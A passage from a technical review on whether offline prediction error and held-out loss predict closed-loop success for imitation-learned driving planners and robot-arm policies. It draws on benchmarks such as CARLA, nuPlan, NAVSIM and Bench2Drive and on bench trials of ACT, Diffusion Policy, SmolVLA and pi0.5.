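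Pinsker's inequality applies to any policy, so it still holds under misspecification. But more demonstrations are no longer guaranteed to make the divergence small, and the candidate with the lower log loss may do worse in rollouts.

### Which human data break the assumptions

People seldom base their choices only on what a data set records. Suppose a cyclist brakes because she hears a car behind her, but the bicycle has no microphone. In the recordings, braking at that spot looks like a random event with a probability of 5%. A policy that brakes at random in 5% of such states reproduces the recorded probabilities exactly but still brakes at the wrong moments. The derivation fails here because the world's terms no longer cancel, since a car is usually there when she brakes but usually not when the policy does. Spencer and colleagues accept that cloning can perform badly when causes like this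 are unrecorded, even with unlimited data. They argue that cloning does recover the demonstrator's policy if the recordings contain everything relevant and cover every state.

Data pooled from many people break the assumptions in another way. Suppose a route has ten forks, and half the riders always go left while the others always go right. A policy without memory can do no better than guess 50/50 at each fork, for a log loss of 0.693 nats per fork. An evaluator who estimates human randomness one fork at a time also gets 0.693 and concludes that the policy is perfect. Yet the policy goes all left or all right in only 0.2% of its runs, while every human does so every time. A policy that remembers its last turn would have a log loss of 0.693 at the first fork and zero afterwards. Information about the individual, such as a chess player's earlier games or a participant's earlier answers, therefore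 affects whole trajectories more than its small effect on accuracy suggests.

The pessimistic results also depend on assumptions. Quadratic growth requires mistakes with lasting effects. This assumption often holds in chess, where a player who loses a queen usually has to finish the game without it. In the Horizon Task, each game brings new slot machines, so a poor choice can affect the payoffs of at most a few later choices, unless the policy takes its own past choices as input and repeats them. Exponential growth requires continuous actions and recordings confined to a narrow range of states. Skilled drivers and practised robot operators produce such recordings because they rarely make mistakes, which leaves a policy few examples of recovery to learn from. A less steady demonstrator's recordings contain worse actions in ordinary states, but they also show how to return to those states after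 a mistake.

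## Driving: prediction error against driving quality

Steering is continuous and good drivers rarely stray from their lane, so a low held-out error on recorded drives guarantees little about how well a model drives. Researchers can test how misleading this error is by scoring a model on recorded drives and then letting it drive in a simulator. Since 2018, such comparisons have found results ranging from an inverse relation between the two scores to a close positive one.

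### Steering error in a simulated town

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to drive in CARLA, a simulator with two towns. The demonstrator was a program with access to the exact map and the position of every other car. Each model received a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and predicted the program's steering angle. The models differed in network depth, training method and amount of data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving. Because the demonstrator was a program, human inconsistency cannot explain the results.

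To measure driving quality, Codevilla and colleagues had each model drive 25 trips to assigned destinations, in a town and weather absent from its training data. They repeated this at eleven stages of training, discarded the half of the results with the largest steering error, and correlated the error of the rest with the share of trips completed. For average squared error on ordinary recorded driving, the absolute correlation was only 0.39, so the error accounted for about 15% (0.39 squared) of the variation in the share of trips completed.

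Changing the test data made a large difference:

| Recordings used to compute the steering error | Size of the correlation with success | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera, ordinary driving | 0.39 | 15% |
| Front camera, driving with added noise | 0.54 | 29% |
| Front camera and two side cameras | 0.77 | 59% |

The noise briefly pushed the steering, and the demonstrator then steered back. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resembled what the front camera would show if the car had turned away from its line. Both additions test the model on states that are away from the demonstrator's usual path and that the model is likely to reach through its own errors. Codevilla and colleagues conclude that test data should include recoveries from disturbances.

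### Better measures on the same recordings

Many data sets contain only front-camera recordings of ordinary driving, so Codevilla and colleagues also tried other ways of scoring such recordings. Average absolute steering error had a correlation of 0.61 with driving success. Sorting the steering angles into left, straight and right and counting mismatches gave 0.65. Counting the frames in which the error exceeded a set fraction of the demonstrator's steering angle gave 0.64. With a fraction of 10%, a one-degree error is acceptable in a 20-degree turn but not on an almost straight road. This test is so strict that a model which completed 96% of its trips in the training town failed it on 89% of frames.

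Neither weighting errors by speed nor adding them up over several steps gave a better correlation with success than plain absolute error. Both ideas were plausible, since a mistake has larger consequences in a fast car, and adding up errors should distinguish a steady pull to one side, which leads to a crash, from harmless jitter.

Developers mostly want to know which version of a model to keep. Codevilla and colleagues compared versions that differed in one design choice at a time, testing six choices in each of two towns, for 12 comparisons. The version with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of them, and choosing by the relative-error measure would have found the best driver in 10. Choosing at random would have found it in about 5, because some comparisons had only two versions and others ended in a tie for the best driver.

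How well a model drives also depends on the measure used. The average share of the route that a model covered and the distance it drove between infractions, such as collisions, had a correlation of only 0.44. A low correlation between prediction error and one measure of driving may therefore be due to the driving measure rather than the prediction error.

Codevilla and colleagues also compared two models with similar prediction errors. One had trained on the front camera with squared error, the other on three cameras with absolute error. The first crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the second completed most of its trips. On the recorded drives, both often deviated from the demonstrator's steering, but the first made one large, brief error in a turn. Such an error hardly changes the average, because two seconds of wrong steering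 in a ten-minute drive affects only one frame in 300.

Recordings of human drivers show the same imbalance between straight roads and turns. Codevilla and colleagues tested how well three existing models predicted whether the driver would accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right in 1,816 dashboard videos. The simplest model was right 78.0% of the time overall and 90.0% on straight roads, but only 32.4% in turns. The best model scored 83.3%, 90.4% and 50.7%. The two models therefore differed by 5 points overall but by 18 points in turns, a difference that overall accuracy obscured, as it did the cyclist's braking. None of these models drove a car, so these results can't establish whether accuracy in turns predicts driving quality better than overall accuracy does.

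### Copying what the driver just did

A policy that receives the car's speed or recent path can also reach a low error without learning to interpret the road, just as the rule that repeated the cyclist's last action did.

Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the car logs ten frames a second. She keeps her foot on the brake in 299 of the 300 frames and pulls away in the last. The rule "if the speed is zero, stay stopped" is right 99.7% of the time. Recognising the green light would correct only one prediction in 300, so training does little to teach the policy to recognise it. A policy that follows this rule stops at the first red light and never moves again. Robot arms can fail to start for a similar reason.

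Researchers call this causal confusion, because the policy treats a consequence of the driver's decision as its cause. A standard example is a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver brakes, and the light stays on for the next few seconds. The light is then a better predictor of braking than the pedestrian, who may be small or half hidden. But when the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so a policy that relies on it does not brake for the pedestrian. Removing the light from the input would raise the policy's error on recorded drives but make it drive more safely.

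Unlike compounding error, causal confusion can occur in familiar states. The stopped car fails even though the recordings contain many cars waiting at red lights.

### Planning without looking at the road

For several years, developers of driving software compared their systems on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city drives. The software plans where the car will be over the next three seconds, and the score is the distance in metres between the planned and actual positions.

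Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, gave a small network the car's past path and motion but no camera images or other information about the road. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of systems that used such information. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the past path came from the human driver and could give away the answer. They removed it and left only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a driving command, and the network still did as well as the best camera-based systems. The table compares it with UniAD and VAD, two widely used systems that plan from camera images:

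| Planner | Uses cameras | Planner receives the car's motion | Average error | Planned paths that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | no | yes | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| Small network | no | yes | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 1.9% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 3.8% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 2.5% |

Without data on the car's motion, both camera systems had a larger error than a rule that drives straight ahead at the current speed, so their skill score against that rule would be negative. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the data is straight driving, which partly explains the rule's lower error.

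They also tested what VAD relies on when it has both kinds of input. When they replaced the camera images with blank ones, its ability to detect objects and lanes collapsed, but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they gave it a false speed of 100 metres per second, it planned absurd paths. A system that ignores blank cameras would be dangerous on a real road, but this problem doesn't show up in its displacement error.

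The last column of the table shows a measure that Li and colleagues added. On this measure, the small network does almost twice as badly as UniAD with motion data, although its displacement error is lower. Cameras therefore contribute something that the standard score does not capture.

### Opposite rankings in nuPlan

The two kinds of evaluation conflict most clearly on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It gives each planner two scores from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path follows the human's over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score measures progress, collisions, comfort and staying on the road while the planner drives in 15-second simulations.

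Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared learned planners with the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a traffic formula more than twenty years old. IDM follows the centre of the lane and sets its acceleration by

$$\text{acceleration}=a\,\big[\,1-(v/u)^{k}-(m/d)^{2}\,\big]$$

Here v is the car's speed, u the target speed, d the distance to the car ahead, m the safety margin and a the maximum acceleration. The parameter k controls how early the car eases off. On an empty road the car accelerates until its speed nears u, and it stops accelerating when the gap d shrinks to m. Nothing in the formula comes from human demonstrations.

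| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, traffic reacts | Closed-loop, traffic replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules, with a learned addition | 84 | 92 | 93 |
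| The human's own path | recording | 100 | 80 | 94 |

Among the first six planners, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the closed-loop score with reacting traffic is −0.77, so planners that predict human driving more accurately tend to drive worse. Dauner and colleagues illustrate this with a scene in which IDM chose a different lane from the human and stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open, a small network they developed, chose the human's lane, but its small errors compounded until it left the road.

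Two results in the study fit the shortcut explanation. Dauner and colleagues tested a version of PDM-Open that had no information about the route. Adding the car's motion over the previous two seconds raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score with reacting traffic from 51 to 38. For a version that received the centre line of its lane, adding this history made almost no difference, so a useful description of the road may make a planner less likely to copy its past motion. PlanCNN, which drives best among the learned planners, receives no information about the car's own motion. Dauner and colleagues suggest that this may be why it drives better and predicts worse, though PlanCNN also differs from the others in design.

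PDM-Hybrid shows that the open-loop score can change without any change in driving. It adds learned corrections to the path planned by PDM-Closed, but only to the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds before it receives a new plan, so the car moves as it would under PDM-Closed. The corrections raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84. Dauner and colleagues therefore discourage using open-loop scores as a main measure of planning. For judging human likeness, they recommend comparing only about the first two seconds.

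The closed-loop results have weaknesses too. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, points out that the reacting cars also follow IDM, which may favour a planner built on the same assumptions. That can't fully explain the results, because IDM also beat every learned planner when the other cars simply replayed their recordings. PDM-Closed has a further advantage because the formula it uses to choose between possible paths closely resembles the benchmark's own. The human's path scores only 80 with reacting traffic, in part because the simulator's controller sometimes drifts from it. A high nuPlan score therefore shows good driving by the benchmark's standards, but is little evidence of whether the driving resembles a person's.

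### Scoring a plan by its consequences

NAVSIM, a later benchmark, keeps the speed of an open-loop test but replaces distance from the human's path with an estimate of what the plan would lead to. The planner receives one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds. The software then works out what would happen if the car followed the plan while all other traffic moved as recorded. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula for the score:

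$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC stands for causing no collision and DAC for staying within the drivable area. The other three terms cover the time left before a possible collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). A plan that is perfect except for making only 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.92. If the same plan leaves the drivable area, DAC and the score are both zero. A planner can pass a parked lorry on the opposite side from the human driver without losing points, so the NAVSIM score measures how well the planner drives rather than how closely it matches the human.

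Wang and colleagues asked whether this score predicts results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting another vehicle. They found eight planners with published results on both benchmarks:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
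|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation is 0.90, and the two benchmarks order only 3 of the 28 pairs of methods differently. In those three pairs, SafeDrive falls behind Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, and DriveSuprim falls behind SparseDriveV2. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between plain displacement error and the driving score among seven methods.

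With only eight planners, the true correlation could lie between about 0.5 and 0.98, by a standard approximation. The planners also differ in sensors, network size and training data. One planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points from run to run, so chance may explain some of the three reversals, which have gaps of 6 to 9 points.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to excessive caution, which they say loses points for slow driving in closed loop. Their data do not support this well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than the two planners that overtook it, and the Bench2Drive protocol used for these scores reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it.

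Of the individual terms, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score, at 0.83, while avoiding collisions had only 0.45. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, and with so little variation, the lower correlation is not evidence that collisions matter less.

### Why good plans still fail in turns

A driving model can score well on NAVSIM and still fail at turns when it drives. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. Four models produced successful plans for 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's own turns. When the same models drove in the simulators, they passed between 9% and 68% of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100%.

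NAVSIM cannot detect most of these failures because it starts each plan from a state that a human driver reached or, in its second version, from positions close to the human's path. Gao and colleagues tested a model called garage by measuring how often its planned position two seconds ahead fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path. Inside junctions, this happened in 2% to 3% of frames when the model planned from the human's states, and in 12% when it planned from states it had reached itself.

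They also changed the car's position and heading to find out which errors matter. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed, but only when it was rotated to one particular side, which differed between models. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused a failure in only 1 of 176 runs. They then tried to fix failed turns by rotating each plan by the difference between the car's heading and the human's, usually less than 2 degrees. This fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction fixed 3.

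Gao and colleagues then took an open-source lane-keeping model and trained 5% of its parameters. In one of the simulators, training on recorded drives raised its pass rate in turns from 19% to 51%. A second stage, in which the model drove and learned from corrections in the states it reached, as in DAgger, raised the rate to 76%. This stage also added rules for choosing speed, but they had no clear effect on turns. Leaving out the corrected states lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 points in each of the three simulators.

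Gao and colleagues pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the model to steer back. The model learned to recover from these pushes, but it handled ordinary turns no better than a version that had just trained for longer. Noisy driving made Codevilla and colleagues' test more informative, but a test built on artificial pushes could still give too much credit to a model that has learned only to recover from them.

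### When the simulator does some of the driving

Closed-loop scores depend on the simulator as well as the policy. One of Gao and colleagues' models passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another. Models usually did best in the simulator their developers had used for training or reported results on. They passed 64% of turns there on average, compared with 36% in the other two.

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic problem with Bench2Drive. A controller converts the planner's path into steering, but under certain conditions it ignores that path and steers towards the next point on the official route. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames, so the benchmark was correcting drift that a closed-loop test should reveal.

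Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this behaviour off and repeated the test on a standard subset of ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20 and it completed no route successfully, while VAD's score stayed at 52. A program that ignored all sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the route point scored 49 under the original rules. Ten routes give only rough scores, but a drop as large as UniAD's is hard to attribute to chance.

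UniAD already ranked last on both benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so correcting its score alone would leave the correlation at 0.90. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested only UniAD and VAD this way, so it is unclear whether the other seven planners would keep their ranks.

The benchmark's comfort score has a similar fault. It is the share of one-second intervals without abrupt movements, so a car that never moves gets a perfect score. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still.

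### Where lower error did mean better driving

The best evidence that open-loop error can be a good guide to driving quality comes from the driverless taxi company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of one design on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models had between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters and predicted the next movements of the car and other road users. Held-out log loss fell smoothly as training compute grew.

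They then adapted models from this series to follow a route and had them drive in 30-second simulations. The number of failures fell along a similar curve:

$$\eta(C)=a\,C^{b}+K$$

Here C is the computing power, η is the number of failures, a and b are fitted constants with b below zero, and K is the number of failures that remain however large C becomes. Within this series, models with lower log loss also drove better. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no such relation because they compared systems that differed in design, size and training objective all at once. A developer can therefore learn a good deal from recorded drives about whether a larger version of the same model will drive better.

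Some features of the study probably strengthened the relation. The models chose from a fixed list of small movements instead of predicting exact positions, which Baniodeh and colleagues suspect reduces compounding error. At each step, the software sampled 128 possible paths and mostly favoured the one closest to the others, which filters out unusual mistakes. The researchers also adjusted the models to be about equally assertive. Otherwise, a larger model might have failed more often simply because it drove more assertively.

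A simulation counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. The failure count therefore measures similarity to the human driver as well as safety, and a model that predicts human driving better should fail less often. Because the published curve combines collisions with the other failures, it cannot show how much of the improvement was in safety.

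*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts collisions and road departures separately. In its simulations, both became rarer as a cloned model trained on more recorded scenes, though adding scenes beyond about 20,000 helped little. This supports the view that more demonstrations improve closed-loop driving, but the experiment did not compare driving quality with open-loop error.

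Harder test scenes can also make open-loop error more informative. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that the problem is the choice of test data and measures, not open-loop evaluation itself. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *DriveE2E*, using 800 traffic scenes from 15 busy Beijing intersections, which they rebuilt in CARLA. The scenes include U-turns, yellow lights and conflicts with pedestrians and other vehicles.

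| Planner | Average error over 1 and 2 seconds | Scenes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35% |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 30% |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10% |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1% |

AD-MLP, the network without camera input that did so well on nuScenes, had by far the largest error here and also drove the worst. Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop evaluation still has some value when the scenes are varied and difficult.

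AD-MLP's average error after one second was 4.98 metres, which looks too large to be caused only by the difficulty of the scenes. Even if a driver brakes as hard as possible, at about 8 metres per second squared, predicting that the car will keep its speed gives an error of only 4 metres after one second (½ × 8 × 1²). A network that receives the car's speed should be able to do at least that well in ordinary traffic, so something may have gone wrong in AD-MLP's training or in how it received its data. This doubt does not affect the comparison between TCP and the three better planners, which still supports Yu and colleagues' conclusion.

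The three best planners rank differently by error than by success. VAD had the lowest error but completed only 35% of the scenes, while UniAD completed 47%. With about 200 test scenes, chance alone would not usually produce a 12-point gap. The other cars in these simulations replayed their recorded paths without reacting to the planner, so the results cannot show which planner copes better with drivers who do react.

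## Robot arms: held-out error against success on the bench

When a robot arm is tested in closed loop, someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. A held-out score that predicted success would save most of this work. Cowling tested whether held-out scores predict success by comparing them with results on the bench (a real arm at a real table) for four types of policy.

### Four policies and a green ball

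The arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it into a basket within 30 seconds, ignoring two red balls. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations by moving a second arm that the robot copied. Cowling held out 25 of them and drew training sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 from the rest, with each set containing all the smaller ones.

All four types of policy use action chunking. ACT and Diffusion Policy learn the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ start from large models already trained on recordings of other robots. Cowling trained several models of each type on each set, varying only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. Cowling also trained a second version of Diffusion Policy on recordings trimmed to remove the idle seconds before the operator began to move. The comparison covers 82 checkpoints (saved copies of a model) and 930 rollouts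 with the balls in ten fixed layouts.

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a companion paper, Cowling gives the bench results. Each success rate in the table comes from 20 to 50 rollouts:

| Policy type | Success, 12 demonstrations | Success, 50 | Success, 200 | Arm never started (all set sizes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 45% | 88% | 0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 40% | 68% | 73% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 53% | 38% | 47% |
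| Diffusion Policy, trimmed recordings | 0% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | 0% | 0% | 10% | 96% |

Cowling's main held-out score is action error over the steps the robot would carry out before planning again. That is 24 steps for Diffusion Policy, 50 for SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, and 100 for ACT. At 30 steps per second, Diffusion Policy has to predict the operator's movements 0.8 seconds ahead and ACT 3.3 seconds ahead. Error levels are therefore comparable only between policies of the same type, or between SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$.

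### Error and the number of demonstrations

Within each type, checkpoints with a lower action error tended to succeed more often. But more demonstrations both lower the error and raise the success rate, so the two would be correlated even if the error gave no other information about success. Cowling therefore simulated bench results in which a checkpoint's chance of success depended only on the number of demonstrations, and recomputed the rank correlation. A correlation of −1 would mean that a checkpoint with a lower error always succeeded more often.

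| Policy type | Measured correlation | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among models trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, original | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The number of training demonstrations alone predicted a model's success about as well as its held-out error did.

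None of the correlations in the last column differs significantly from zero. This is weaker evidence against the score than it looks, because ten rollouts per checkpoint leave a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. When Cowling tested the same checkpoint twice, the two results differed by two successes in ten on average. The differences among ACT models trained on the same data were no larger than chance would produce, and the same was true of the $\pi_{0.5}$ models, so there was little for any score to predict. SmolVLA is a better test because its four models trained on the same 200 demonstrations differed by more than chance would produce. They moved the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, yet their action errors differed by only about 1%.

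Policy types with larger held-out errors tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of +0.90 between error and success at 200 demonstrations. Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. ACT had the highest error and, with 200 demonstrations, the highest success rate.

The unequal prediction lengths may explain much of this inversion, since the policy with the lowest error was scored over 24 steps and the one with the highest over 100. Cowling also suggests that ACT's error is high because it predicts something close to the average when several movements are reasonable, while the other types choose one. But that should make ACT's error lower than theirs, because the other types score worse whenever the operator chose a different movement.

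SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ can be compared fairly. At 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of its rollouts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%. Policies with almost equal errors can therefore differ by 35 percentage points in success rate, though this pair is hardly evidence that a lower error means a worse policy.

### Arms that never start

Nearly all of that difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm from its rest position. The motors were working, and the arm followed the policy's commands, which kept it almost exactly where it was.

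The cause was probably that the operator waited before moving in each demonstration, for a median of 2.8 seconds, or 84 steps. Diffusion Policy predicts 48 steps at a time and SmolVLA 50, so for roughly the first 34 steps of a typical recording, the correct prediction for both is no movement. On the bench, a policy that has learned this holds the arm still, receives nearly the same camera images as before, and will probably predict no movement again. ACT predicts 100 steps, so even its first prediction has to include the beginning of the movement. Cowling proposes this explanation but notes that it does not fit $\pi_{0.5}$, which predicts 50 steps and started moving every time.

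The held-out recordings cannot contain this failure, because the operator always moved in the end and no frame shows an arm that has waited too long. A policy that tends to freeze even scores slightly better on them, because holding still is correct during the idle opening. The driving model that stays stopped at a green light has the same problem.

Cowling tested the explanation by cutting the idle openings, about 17% of all frames, and retraining Diffusion Policy with the same settings. In the four directly comparable pairs of models, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts (5%) to 34 of 70 (49%). The held-out error rose slightly.

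However, Cowling also trimmed the held-out recordings, so the two errors are averages over different frames. If the untrimmed models had almost no error on the idle frames, removing those frames would by itself raise their average error by about a fifth. The trimmed models may therefore have predicted the rest of the movement better than the scores suggest. Even so, the tenfold increase in success could not have been predicted from the scores.

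Idle openings were only part of the cause. The bench was dimmer than the room had been during recording, and under brighter light Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50. Testing a model on recordings made in the original light can't reveal this kind of weakness. Cowling also retrained two of these models while keeping a running average of their weights. They started in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for the earlier versions. Yet held-out error differed by at most 1.5% within the study's pairs of models trained with and without averaging. With only two retrained models, the improvement could come from the averaging or from luck in training.

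### When the arm does start

For SmolVLA, action error correlated only weakly with how often the arm started (−0.18) but strongly with success once it had started (−0.81). With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the rollouts in which it started and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%, which is consistent with their nearly equal action errors.

The correlation of −0.81 covers models trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Over that range, SmolVLA's success among started rollouts rose from 11% to 71%, so the number of demonstrations might again predict success just as well, but Cowling does not report this check for started rollouts. The result does show that a single success rate can combine two different abilities, starting the task and handling the ball. Between 50 and 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA's overall success fell from 53% to 38% because the arm started less often, while its skill at handling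 the ball held steady.

### Why the loss rises while the actions improve

Action error is only one of the two held-out scores that Cowling computed. The other is the policy's own training loss, measured on the held-out recordings. ACT's loss is itself an error in the actions, and the two scores agreed. For the other types the loss measures something else, as their training procedure shows:

1. The training program takes a demonstrated sequence of actions and adds random noise to it, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot.
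2. The network receives the noisy sequence and the camera images, and predicts the noise. In flow matching, the variant that SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ use, it predicts the direction back to the clean sequence.
3. The loss is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over all levels of noise.
4. On the robot there is no demonstrated sequence to start from. The policy begins with pure noise and cleans it in many small steps until a sequence of actions remains.

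The held-out loss measures how well the policy removes noise from a human action in a single step, while action error measures how far the final action is from the human's when the policy starts from pure noise and runs every step.

Suppose that in some held-out frame the operator turned a joint to 14°, while in the most similar training frame the angle was 10°. The loss calculation adds 1° of noise and asks the network to repair 15°. Early in training, the network might leave the number almost unchanged, which is off by only 1°. But it has not yet learned which movement suits which image, so from pure noise it might produce 22°. After long training, it has memorised the 10° movement and produces it in both cases:

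| | Repair of 15° | Repair error | Action from pure noise | Action error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 15° | 1° | 22° | 8° |
| Late in training | 10° | 4° | 10° | 4° |

The repair error has quadrupled while the action error has halved. The loss can exaggerate this further. If a is the demonstrated action, σ the size of the noise and $\varepsilon$ a random number, the network receives $a+\sigma\varepsilon$. A predicted noise of $\hat\varepsilon$ implies a repaired action $\hat a$, and the two errors are related by

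$$(\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon)^2=\frac{(\hat a-a)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

A 4° error adds 16 to the loss when the noise level σ is 1° but only 0.16 when σ is 10°. The loss therefore gives heavy weight to errors on actions with little added noise, although on the robot the policy has to choose its movement while the noise is still large.

Cowling found that, for SmolVLA and both versions of Diffusion Policy at every set size, held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and then rose to between 2 and 5.3 times that value. Over the same period, action error stayed about the same when there were few demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, it fell by 12% for SmolVLA and by 29% for Diffusion Policy on the original recordings. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run at its first checkpoint, where action error was up to 41% higher than at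 the end.

Cowling did not test directly whether these policies memorise, but other work makes it plausible that they do. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) argues that a diffusion policy works much like a lookup table, finding the most similar training image and replaying the movement that went with it. When the researchers showed such a policy pictures of cats and dogs, it still produced a movement from its training data.

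Diffusion models that generate images behave similarly. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), training and held-out loss both fell until the models began to copy training images, and then diverged. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) found that held-out loss starts to rise later when the training set is larger. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) found that the damage occurs at medium noise levels, where a denoiser that only matches its input to 1,000 stored images makes almost no error on those images but a large error on new ones.

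A robot arm often does well to repeat a movement that worked from nearly the same position, although copying is a defect in an image generator. With 200 demonstrations, half of the green balls in the held-out recordings were within 5 mm of a green ball's position in the training data.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its loss

Before diffusion policies became common, roboticists had already found that selecting checkpoints by held-out loss could give bad policies. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), known as robomimic, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues trained policies on human demonstrations of simulated tasks and tested them at regular intervals during training. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, or the last one, was between 10% and 100% worse than the best. On a task of fitting a square nut over a rod, the best checkpoint succeeded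 in 80.7% of rollouts and the one with the lowest loss succeeded in 2.7%. On a two-arm task, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. Success rates often kept rising long after held-out loss had begun to rise.

Some of the smaller gaps may be luck, but luck can't explain a gap between 80.7% and 2.7%. The researchers tested about 40 checkpoints per run with 50 rollouts each. If every checkpoint had a true success rate of 70%, the best of the 40 would still score about 84% by chance.

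These were not diffusion policies, so their loss must have risen for another reason, possibly overconfidence. The policies predicted a distribution over actions, but the researchers almost entirely ignored its width during rollouts. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a mean that is off by d, the log loss is d²/(2σ²) + ln σ, plus a constant. If d falls from 0.02 to 0.015 while σ shrinks from 0.02 to 0.005, the loss rises from −3.4 to −0.8, even though the action is more accurate.

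Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024) describes two further simulated experiments. Between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps, a diffusion policy's held-out loss more than doubled while its success rate rose from 40% to 63%. By 90,000 steps, both had fallen. An ACT policy's success rate rose from 53% to 62% while its loss fell by only 2%. Action error predicted success no better than loss did in either experiment.

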